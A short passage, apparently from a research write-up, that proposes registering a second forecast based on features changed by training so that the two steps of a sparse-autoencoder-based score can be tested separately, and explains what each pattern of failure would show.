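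A failure would be easier to learn from if the researchers also registered a second forecast, using the features that training changed. This would test the two steps of the SAE-based score separately. If only the second forecast passed, the worked examples in the prompt were a poor guide to which features training would change. If both failed, adding up the activity of the changed features probably doesn't measure how much a domain depends on them. Either result would be evidence against that score, but not against every forecast from a model's internals.
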